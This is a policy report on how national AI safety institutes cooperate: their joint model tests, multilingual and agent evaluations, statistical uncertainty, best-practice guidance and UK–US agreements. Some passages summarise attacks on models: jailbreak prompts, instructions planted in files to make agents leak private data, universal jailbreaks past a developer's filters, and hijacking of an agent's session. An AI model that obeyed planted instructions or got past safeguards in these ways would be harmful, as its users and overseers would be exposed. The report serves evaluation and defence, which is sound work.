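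Chicago Booth Review's *When Financial Regulators Cooperate, Foreign Investors Benefit* (2018) gives more detail from an earlier version of the study, which covered 1,232 funds from 65 countries with $2.2 trillion of investments. Holdings shifted by about 5% towards companies with an American listing. Funds outside the United States shifted by 7% and American funds by only 2%, so most of the benefit of better American supervision went to foreigners. Investors from outside the United States bought more of the SEC-registered securities that trade there, but not more of the unregistered ones, which the SEC supervises less.

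| Outcome | Compared with | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| SEC action against US-listed foreign companies | Companies whose home regulator had not applied | Odds 2.2–2.8 times as high |
| Spreads on foreign-listed shares | Domestic shares in the same market | 25–35% narrower |
| Spreads on the same companies' home shares | Domestic shares in the same market | 6–9% narrower |
| Fund holdings of companies with a US listing | Companies listed only at home | $110 billion higher |
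| Shareholdings across borders | Pairs of countries not yet linked | 11% higher |

The last row comes from Silvers's second study, which used national investment data for 2001–2017.

These are strong results for a non-binding document, and they largely answer the objection that governments promise only what they would have done anyway. The push to sign came from heads of government worried about terrorism rather than from stock markets, and the date on which a country joined often depended on obscure secrecy laws and on how busy the verification team was. It is hard to think of another cause that would have narrowed spreads on the same shares in the same quarters. Still, Silvers accepts that this is not a randomised experiment, and the three studies are not independent checks on one another, because he wrote or co-wrote all of them.

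The studies also measure more than the effect of signing. Many countries had to change their laws before they could join, and Silvers treats those changes as part of the memorandum's effect. That is reasonable because the memorandum prompted them, but it means the evidence supports a non-binding promise combined with proof of the legal power to keep it, and is of little use for judging a promise alone. A newer study, Silvers (2024), also suggests that enforcement power matters. Cooperation raised the value of foreign companies with an American listing only if they had assets in the United States that the authorities could seize.

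The original IOSCO memorandum did not provide enough help with freezing suspects' money, so members approved an enhanced version in 2016, which runs alongside it. Silvers also warns that as more countries cooperate, those that stay outside become more attractive to people who want to avoid supervision. A country that offered lighter testing might attract AI developers in the same way, although they cannot move as easily as bank deposits.

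### What AI testing has and lacks

Four conditions recur in these cases: something stable to measure, a check on new members, review by peers and a permanent secretariat. Four cases are too few to show which conditions are necessary, and none of the successful arrangements met all four conditions equally well.

| | Acid rain | Measurement institutes | IT certificates | Securities regulators | AI testing |
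|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable object | In part | Yes | Yes, one product version | Not needed, they share records | Only if testers fix the model version |
| Check on new members | No | Review of each declared capability | Yes, for issuers | Yes, of legal powers | No public procedure |
| Peer review | No joint system | Yes | Yes, for issuers | Yes, continuing monitoring | No regular public system |
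| Permanent secretariat | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A stable object is the easiest of these for AI institutes to arrange. If a developer publishes a model's weights, every institute can download an identical copy. If the model is closed, the developer can keep one version available to all the testers. The institutes could then run something much like a key comparison, in which each institute gives the model the same tasks and publishes how far its result is from a reference score.

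They would also have to publish the uncertainty. Suppose one institute records 46% on a set of 200 tasks and another records 54%, with one attempt at each task. If both used the same method, the gap due to chance would be no more than about 10 percentage points in 95% of such comparisons, so an 8-point gap would not show that their methods differed. If each institute averaged ten attempts at each task, that limit would fall to about 3 points, and an 8-point gap would mean that the institutes were doing something differently. The AI institutes' joint tests have already revealed differences of this kind.

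The reference score is a harder problem because, unlike the mass of a kilogram weight, a model's score often rises when a tester gives it better tools or instructions. If every institute put little effort into testing, their average would be precise but far too low. For a dangerous capability, the highest score that others can reproduce may be a better reference than the average. The institutes would also need new tasks regularly, because models improve until they solve nearly all of the old ones.

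Setting up peer review and a secretariat would mostly take money and patience. An institute could invite colleagues from two others to watch an evaluation, as the Common Criteria certifiers do, without revealing the most sensitive test items to the whole Network. A small permanent staff could keep the results and notice when a member stopped taking part. The Network need not wait for such a staff, since the Common Criteria arrangement has lasted without one. But relying on the institutes' spare time would be unwise, because a mature comparison system creates a lot of work.

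A secretariat would not remove the kind of imbalance that delayed the acid rain agreement. Measurement institutes and securities regulators all expect to need one another's help at some point. But frontier AI developers are concentrated in very few countries, so most AI institutes want access and have less to offer in return. They can make themselves more useful by offering expertise in a particular language or type of attack, though that may not be enough when the developers' home government wants to protect its companies.

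AI institutes could benefit most from copying one of IOSCO's four conditions, the check on new members. The Network could ask each institute for documents showing whether it can lawfully receive an unreleased model, protect a developer's secrets and share results with foreign partners. An institute whose contracts with developers forbid sharing would have to disclose this when it applied, before any partner relied on its results.

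## What joint tests and guidance came out of the Seoul statement of intent?

Between May 2024 and July 2026, most of the governments that signed the Seoul statement, together with Kenya, ran three joint testing exercises and wrote one guidance document. They learned more about how tests go wrong than about which models are dangerous.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

The leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US adopted the statement with the EU on 21 May 2024. It has only three numbered paragraphs. According to the text published by the UK government, the signatories "may" exchange tests, share information about what models can do, monitor incidents and set up common technical resources. They "intend" to report progress and promote international standards. They also express a "shared ambition to develop an international network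 among key partners", but the statement gives no date, budget or list of members for it.

That is a weak promise, yet the network existed six months later, partly because the US already wanted to build it. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the network at the same summit, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. The statement may therefore have recorded an American plan as much as it created a common one, though the other ten signatories gave that plan useful backing.

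The members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) affirms the Seoul statement and sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The members plan to work towards common best practices for testing, possibly through joint exercises, and their planned work on guidance includes shared approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results.

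CSIS had counted Germany and Italy as potential members because they signed in Seoul, but neither joined in its own right. Kenya joined without having signed. The founders describe themselves as AI safety institutes and "government mandated offices", so having a body that could do the work probably mattered more for membership than a leader's signature.

### Three institutes test one model

Joint testing began before the launch. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. Specialists from the three institutes met weekly, recorded the settings they chose and used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. The exercise was in effect a small version of the key comparisons that measurement laboratories use. The results appear in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving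 International Testing of Foundation Models*.

One of their benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of grade-school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The score is the percentage of final answers that exactly match the correct one. Another benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension.

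| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first result (%) | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K, after shared debugging (%) | 96.2 | No change reported | No change reported |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score (%) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The first GSM8K results differed by up to 6.5 points, although the teams tested the same model. They exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. One was the limit on how much text the model could produce. If a model reaches the limit while still reasoning, it never gives an answer. The other was parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. If the program picks out the wrong text, it marks a correct solution as wrong. Once the teams had aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, because more than half of the model's apparent mistakes had come from faults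 in the test.

Faults like these usually lower a score. A lower score hardly matters on a school maths test, but on a test of hacking ability it would make a model look safer than it is. An institute working alone might never notice the faults, because 89.9% is a believable result. This is the best evidence from any of the exercises that joint testing is worth the effort.

### Is the remaining gap real?

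After the debugging, the British and American scores on GSM8K still differed by 96.4 − 94.8 = 1.6 points. If the two uncertainties are independent, they combine as

√(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.78,

so the gap is about twice the combined uncertainty. What this means depends on what the ± stands for, which the institutes did not state. Suppose it is one standard error, roughly the typical size of a chance error. A gap this large would then appear about four times in a hundred even if the two methods were equivalent. If it is a 95% confidence interval instead, the standard errors are only about half as large, and chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

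The numbers are more consistent with the standard error. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and a score of 96.4% on that many questions has a standard error of √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319), or 0.5 points. The same formula gives 0.6 points for the British score. Chance is then a possible but not very convincing explanation for the difference between the scores. It is even less likely if both institutes used the full set of questions, because neither could then have drawn an easier selection.

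Differences in the worked examples may explain part of the gap. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples and their scores differed by 0.2 points, while the British team apparently used other examples. Singapore reported no uncertainty for either of its scores, so readers cannot repeat the calculation for its results.

### When testers differ on purpose

On SQuAD2.0, which includes questions that the text does not answer, the institutes chose different prompts to see how much this mattered. They scored the answers with the F1 measure:

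F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's answer. If the reference answer has two words and the model gives both plus two extra words, P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is 0.67. An instruction to be brief can therefore raise the score without improving the model's reading comprehension.

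The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four worked examples and scored 77.5. The American team asked the model to reason first, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and scored 82.7. The 9.4-point gap between the American and British results is too large to be due to chance. But the Americans changed the reasoning and the instructions together, so these runs do not show how much each contributed.

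Each of these scores is valid. The American score is closer to what the model can do when someone tries hard, which a government worried about misuse needs to know. The British score may be closer to what an ordinary user gets. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggested reporting the spread of scores across prompting methods and preregistering tests, which means agreeing on the method before anyone collects data.

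Only the American institute ran the last benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. All the worked examples were in English, which may have lowered the scores in other languages. Members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

They also acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, meaning good models score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. They accepted this because they wanted to study the process. The choice looks right in hindsight, since a harder test would have made the parsing error more difficult to spot.

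### Ten languages and an automated judge

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which the Network presented at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The institutes wanted to know whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, and whether an AI model can reliably grade the answers.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). They translated the prompts, in some cases only partly, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). A third model judged whether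 each answer was acceptable, and human reviewers at the institutes then judged the answers in the languages they knew.

Human reviewers judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time and the other's 73.7%. The institutes did not reveal which was which. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within roughly 10–15% of the English score. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

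The automated judge was less reliable than these small differences require. It disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages:

| | Japanese | Telugu | Mandarin Chinese | Farsi | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human–judge disagreement (%) | 18.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 6.7 |

In Japanese, the judge disagreed with humans by more than the safety gap between most languages, so a ranking based on the judge alone could easily have been wrong. Most often, the tested model opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the user.

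Translation can also change what a prompt tests. Canada's reviewers assessed the Cantonese answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. They pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt about copying it no longer tests whether a model respects copyright there.

Vij and colleagues acknowledge that each result comes from a single run and that most languages had few reviewers. Singapore did the main testing for every language, while Japan and Australia each repeated the tests in one language. The exercise therefore compared human judgements better than it showed whether separate laboratories would get the same result.

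A smaller part of the work dealt with cybersecurity. The UK's institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a French benchmark, for a total of 130,800 runs. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary for the Paris summit, reports that agreeing on prompts and software at the start saved time compared with the pilot. The summary gives no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the prompt's language changed the model's hacking ability.

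### Testing agents

The Network next tested agents, AI systems that carry out a task in steps and use tools such as a web browser or an email account. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources dates this exercise to 17 July 2025 in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed in January 2026 and described two sets of tests.

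Singapore led the joint test on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that nobody could lose real money. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, the user wanted something harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, for example to send private data to a stranger. The rest were risky because the request was vague or careless, as when the user asked the model to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

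The better agent passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The other passed 14% to 35% and averaged 23%. These rates are much lower than those in the language exercise, but they measure competence as well as safety. An agent passes a malicious task by refusing it, and fails a harmless one if it refuses or cannot use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because of execution errors. France's institute concluded that testers should examine the pass rate for each kind of task separately.

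Canada's reviewers found that incompetence could also make an agent look safe. The agents often left harmful tasks unfinished in Farsi because they could not operate the translated tools, but they tended to complete the same tasks in English. The reviewers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves, which is a good reason to repeat such tests whenever a more capable model appears.

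The differences between languages are also uncertain because there were only 156 tasks. The better agent passed 57.1% in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a gap of 9.7 points. If the two sets of results were independent, chance alone would produce gaps of up to about 11 points in 95% of such comparisons. Seah and colleagues sensibly put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

Two other models judged the agents' work, and both did poorly. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human reviewers in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. About 35% of the agents' attempts passed overall, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have disagreed with humans about 35% of the time. The weaker judge did no better than that in its worst languages. Both judges were usually too lenient, though they were stricter than humans in Mandarin Chinese.

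### What the cybersecurity tests found

The UK's institute led the cybersecurity tests of agents. British, Australian and EU teams ran two openly released models, called E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 challenges. They gave each model ten attempts at each task and changed one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark affected success rates the most. With the basic prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%, respectively. Removing one tool or changing the prompt made no significant difference overall. A government told only that a model solved two-thirds of a hacking benchmark would need to know which benchmark was used to interpret the result.

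It would also need to know how the testers counted repeated attempts. Model E solved 49% of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so on 57%, so both scores would change a great deal depending on whether the testers averaged the attempts or counted a task as solved after one success in ten.

Doubling the text allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) brought almost no extra successes. This result may not apply to other models, because Model E often used up its allowance repeating ideas that had already failed. In its 2026 guidance, the Network refers evaluators to British research that found higher success rates on hacking tasks with larger allowances.

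Some failures came from faults in the tests. A keyword search found signs of a faulty environment, such as missing files or unresponsive services, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, four out of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues think more capable models would probably have worked around these problems, but the faults may have made the tested models look weaker than they were.

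The write-up's list of key findings swaps the results for two models. In the detailed results, Model E did worse at higher temperature settings, which make output more random, and Model F was hardly affected.

The three exercises compare as follows:

| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | UK, Singapore, Japan |
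| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Not named |
| Human–judge disagreement | No comparison reported | Up to 18.9% | 15–36% and 23–41% |
| US role | Joint leader | Not listed as a participant, but gave some input | Not listed as a participant |

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States among the participants in the language exercise, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* does not list it among those in the agent exercise. However, in the February 2025 summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes credited American colleagues with input and analysis on cybersecurity, and the agent exercise used a version of Cybench that the American institute had written. The country with the most important developers had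 still gone from leading the joint tests to playing a minor supporting role, and the Network's reports give no reason for the change.

### The change of name

The American institute hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025, where they confirmed the new name. The trade news service MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government called the change a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK also became the Network's coordinator.

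The stated purpose had also shifted. In 2024 the founders wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and reduce harm. In 2025 British ministers stressed public trust and the adoption of AI. According to NIST, the US center takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for American interests. The center had dropped "safety" from its name six months before the Network did, so the Network's new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

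The work changed along with the name, as the emphasis moved from joint tests to written guidance. Both 2025 exercises examined safeguards and harmful behaviour, whereas the 2026 guidance is mostly about measuring capabilities. AISI mentions no new joint test in its account of the July 2026 members' meeting.

### Eight points of consensus

In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of agreement, based on the San Diego discussions and the members' other work. As AISI sets them out, evaluators should:

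- decide what they are evaluating for before they start;
- explain their methods so that others can, in principle, repeat the work;
- match the settings to the purpose, whether that is the model's best performance or its expected performance in real use;
- check the quality of their results even when resources are limited;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
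- give uncertainty estimates and take other steps to make results valid;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few people would object to any of these rules, which limits the list's value as an agreement between governments. The list still has some substance, because the institutes had broken some of the rules themselves. For example, the pilot report did not fully explain its methods, so readers cannot tell what the ± meant.

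Members left five questions open, and by July individual institutes had written about three of them. Singapore's institute discussed how to test whole AI systems rather than models alone, Canada's discussed what information evaluators should share, and France's discussed what to do first when resources are limited. The other two questions were how flexible report templates should be and whether evaluations should start from a "risk model", an account of how a measured ability could lead to real harm.

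### The best-practice document of July 2026

The Network completed its first guidance document when members met in Seoul in July 2026, two years after the statement of intent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and score the answers automatically. Its main steps are:

1. **Define the purpose.** Evaluators write down why they are testing and exactly what ability they want to measure.
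2. **Choose the test.** They check whether a benchmark measures that ability, whether it is too easy or too hard, and whether the model may have seen the questions in training.
3. **Design the procedure.** They fix the scoring rules so that results are comparable. They may vary the prompts between models if they want to see each model's best performance.
4. **Draw out the model's abilities.** They try different prompts and settings, record every change, and keep the questions for the final score separate from those they used for tuning.
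5. **Write the code.** They number each version so that a result can be traced to the software that produced it.
6. **Run the test.** They start with small trials, then run the full test and keep complete logs.
7. **Look for errors.** They read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test, and they report the uncertainty of the results.

Several of these steps address problems from the joint exercises. Evaluators should compare an automated judge with human judgements on a representative sample and report how many attempts a model had. Complete logs let evaluators find a parsing error like Singapore's.

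The Network's most specific advice is to keep the questions used for tuning separate from those used for the final result. An evaluator who adjusts a prompt until the score improves, and then reports that score, is partly reporting luck. The Network suggests using two to five questions for early exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. It notes that a very large benchmark needs a smaller tuning share. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, this split leaves 40 to 60 for the final score. If the model solves half of them with one attempt each, the 95% margin of error is about 13 to 16 points either way. Evaluators with smaller benchmarks need to be even more careful, since Cybench, for example, would have only 8 to 12 tasks left.

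Much of the document follows American work. On 30 January 2026 the US center published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three main parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The Network's document covers the first two in the same order and repeatedly refers readers to the American draft for details. NIST had said in February that the Network's consensus reflected many of the center's own efforts.

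In this choice between two protocols, one country had a detailed text ready, and the others found it more useful to build on that text than to write a rival. The United States also kept considerable influence over the guidance, although it was not named in the joint tests. The drawback is that the Network relied on an unfinished document, which the American center could still change without asking the other members.

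### Which kind of standard is it?

The document is a real result as published guidance. It is specific enough to prevent common mistakes, and ten members with different interests put their names to it. But the Network has not described any way to check who follows it.

The joint tests and guidance only partly amount to a shared method. In the pilot and the cybersecurity tests of agents, several institutes ran the same tests and compared results, but they agreed on a method for each exercise only. The guidance does not require particular settings. The British and American teams could both have followed it in 2024 and still recorded SQuAD2.0 scores more than nine points apart, although readers would have known why. A fully shared method would specify the benchmark, prompts, number of attempts and scoring rule, and the institutes would use it on each important new model.

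The document is guidance, not a formal standard. Phrases such as "where possible" and "as a starting point" suit advice to a skilled evaluator, but an assessor could not use them to decide whether a laboratory passes. The Network also leaves some basic questions open, including whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Lawmakers may refer to such guidance, but that would not make it a certification scheme.

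The Seoul signatories promised to promote "the development and adoption of international standards", and they have made a modest start. They have also exchanged tests and built some shared resources, including translated prompts and software that others can use. Their exercises offer much less evidence of progress on monitoring incidents or sharing information about unreleased models, and all the models they named in the joint tests were already public.

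### Does the Network avoid the hardest tests?

The best-practice document leaves out most of the tests that bear directly on danger. It excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, assessments that need specialist experts, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves what a person can do. It is therefore of little use to a government that wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur make a weapon or might disobey its operators.

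Shortly before the launch, outside researchers Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) advised members in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* to choose topics that were urgent for safety, suited the institutes' skills and gained from collaboration. They particularly suggested agreement on safety frameworks, in which companies set out how they will deal with dangerous capabilities. Guidance on automated benchmarks meets the last two criteria, but it is hard to call it the most urgent subject.

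The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says it chose automated tests because they take few resources to repeat on many models and new evaluators will probably run them first. Tests of agents raise further problems, for which the Network refers readers to other guidance. It may cover the omitted fields later.

The joint exercises support this order of work. Three well-funded institutes needed help from one another to get matching scores on school maths problems. When they moved on to testing agents, an automated judge disagreed with humans in up to 41% of cases, and some tasks were broken. If the Network had issued firm rules for testing agents in 2025, evaluators around the world might have copied those faults.

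Secrecy is another obstacle to joint testing. According to AISI, Canada's institute argues for openness in its article on sharing information but would withhold sensitive data on weapons and hacking. Ten governments are unlikely to share such material freely, so joint tests of the most dangerous abilities will probably remain with two or three institutes that trust each other, as in the British and American tests of models before release.

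These reasons weaken with time. The European Commission had already warned, in its account of the agent exercise, that traditional methods were insufficient for autonomous agents, but the Network's guidance still left agents out a year later. The Network also acknowledges in the guidance that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, and this could happen to the Network itself.

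Members have known about the harder subjects from the beginning. The version of their February 2025 summary on Singapore's website, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), lists cybersecurity, chemical and biological capabilities, and software research as fields that need robust tests. The version for the Paris summit names only cybersecurity.

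The 2026 document excludes the interpretation of results, even though the founders planned shared approaches to it in their mission statement. This is the hardest omission to defend. Technical immaturity only partly explains it, since governments' interests differ much more on which scores should cause alarm than on how to keep logs. AISI named agents as a priority for the next round of guidance and did not mention interpretation.

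## What have memoranda between two governments delivered, and what happened when politics changed?

In their April 2024 memorandum, the British and American institutes said they intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They did so within eight months, when they tested Llama 3.1 with Singapore. Their other promises were vaguer, with nothing outsiders could count, and the public record on them is incomplete.

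The ministers who signed the memorandum, Gina Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, expected a lot from it. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, it took effect immediately and would allow the institutes to work "seamlessly" with one another. The promises in this table come from the UK government's summary:

| Promise | Public record to December 2026 | Kept? |
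|---|---|---|
| Develop a shared approach to evaluations | Some common software and reporting, mostly separate tests | In part |
| Run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model | Llama 3.1 in late 2024, Kimi K3 in 2026 | Yes |
| Collaborate on technical research | Both institutes attacked Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 | In part |
| Explore staff exchanges | No public record of an exchange | Unknown |
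| Share information | Joint reports on two unreleased models in 2024, little visible since | In part |
| Work with other governments on testing standards | The Network's guidance of July 2026, no formal standard | In part |
| Develop similar partnerships with other countries | The Network and several two-country agreements | Yes |

The institutes promised only to "explore" staff exchanges, so a single conversation would have kept that promise. Information sharing is also hard to judge, because two institutes that handle confidential results properly leave no public record of sharing them.

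### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In autumn 2024 the two institutes went further than the memorandum required and tested two American models before release. These were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both models are long obsolete, but these seem to be the only joint reports on unreleased models that the institutes have published.

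The institutes tested Claude and o1 for skills in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tried to get past Claude's safeguards. Each institute had access to each model for a limited period. Staff ran a small set of development tasks, checked the results for faults and adjusted the prompts before running the full tests. They had to go through this cycle twice with o1 because the early version they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output.

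In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes describe their work as "separate but complementary tests". The hacking tests are a good example. The American institute used Cybench, the public set of 40 challenges, while the British one used 47 challenges, of which it had developed 32 privately. These are the main scores from the two exercises:

| Model and test | Institute | New model (%) | Best comparison model (%) |
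|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5 | 35 |
| Claude: hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK | 36 | 29 |
| Claude: improving machine-learning models | US | 57 | 48 |
| Claude: software engineering | UK | 66 | 64 |
| Claude: general reasoning | UK | 47 | 35 |
| o1: 40 public hacking challenges, ten attempts | US | 45 | 35 |
| o1: the same challenges, average single attempt | US | 35 | 30 |
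| o1: hacking, "technical non-expert" level | UK | 79 | 90 |
| o1: hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK | 46 | 46 |

The differences are mostly small. On the American hacking test, Claude solved one fewer of the 40 tasks than the best comparison model, and o1's ten-point lead amounts to four tasks. Suppose o1 solved every task the other model did, plus four more. If two equally capable models differed on only four tasks, one of them would solve all four about one time in eight, so luck could easily explain even this result.

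The British scores also rose between the two reports, although the models used for comparison had not changed. In November, the upgraded Claude solved 36% of the apprentice-level challenges, and none of the three older models solved more than 29%. For the o1 report a month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) chose comparison models from the same four, and the best of them scored 46%. The British institute may have allowed more attempts or improved its tools, and chance may have played some part, since only some of the 47 challenges were at this level. A reader who compared o1's December score with Claude's November score would see a ten-point lead for o1, but in the December test o1 only equalled the best of the older models.

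US AISI's biology findings from the Claude test are public, but UK AISI withheld its own, presumably because they were sensitive. The institutes' full report describes multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. Without extra tools, Claude did significantly worse than human experts in every area except reading data tables. With bioinformatics software, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

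Both institutes got around Claude's safeguards. The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which worked in most cases, and the British testers added some of their own. This is the only part of the exercise where two separate tests clearly supported the same conclusion.

So "joint" meant that the institutes agreed on the subjects, tested during the same period, discussed each other's methods and published one report. They also shared some infrastructure. For the o1 test, the American institute adapted Cybench to run on Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Unlike with Llama, they did not run the same tests and compare scores. Dividing the work is sensible when access is short, because the institutes can test more. But it meant that neither institute could have caught an error like the one that lowered Singapore's maths score, because nobody else was running that test.

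The institutes gave their early findings to the developers before release, in time to act on them. They published the Claude results on 19 November, four weeks after the model came out. In both reports, the institutes warn readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model is safe to release.

### What the institutes have done together since 2024

Cooperation continued in a different form after the American administration changed in January 2025. Both institutes spent part of that year attacking the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous questions and answers. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the institutes found several ways past the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic changed the filters' design as a result.

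The American and British bodies divided their work with OpenAI by subject. The American center, by then called CAISI, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. It found two, and could take control of a user's session in about half of its attempts by combining them with techniques for hijacking AI agents. Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute concentrated on biological misuse. OpenAI describes this work as ongoing and not tied to the launch of any one model.

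These results were more useful than the 2024 scores because a developer can fix a flaw in a filter, but can do little with the knowledge that its model solved 36% of a set of challenges. However, neither institute needed the other to find such flaws. The 2025 work shows that both governments helped the same companies, but it is much weaker evidence that they worked together.

In summer 2026 the institutes released the latest joint publication found for this report, a preliminary assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. According to UK AISI, they found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Neither government had to expose an American company's weaknesses to publish the assessment.

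Secrecy may explain why the two institutes have published so little on American models. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House, citing national security, told CAISI to stop releasing public reports on its evaluations of advanced models. The Kimi K3 assessment seems to have come out after this instruction, so the policy evidently still allowed some publication. Outsiders cannot tell how often, if at all, the two institutes still compare results on unreleased American models.

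### Governments do not own the models

The UK–US memorandum could not provide access to unreleased models, because neither government had any to share. Each institute had to make its own arrangements with the developers.

The American institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024, five months after the memorandum. NIST said the institute would have access to the companies' models before and after release, and planned to give the companies feedback "in close collaboration" with the British institute. The joint tests that autumn therefore depended on both the memorandum, which allowed the institutes to work together, and the company agreements, which gave them models to test.

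CAISI reached similar deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to the aggregator Particle News, the deals allow testing in classified settings and on model versions without safeguards, and specialists from other agencies take part. Officials hurried to complete the deals after an early version of Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful line of models, proved able to find and exploit software flaws on a large scale.

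Britain has parallel agreements. Its published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not compel the companies to hand over a model. In December 2025 UK AISI announced a further research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and Microsoft announced a British partnership around the same time as its American one.

The two governments' positions are less equal than these matching agreements suggest. Most leading developers are American, so Washington can restrict what they share abroad, and in summer 2026 it began to do so. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, explains that the order lets developers voluntarily give the US government a preview of powerful new models before any other "trusted partner" receives one. The threshold for including a model in the scheme is classified.

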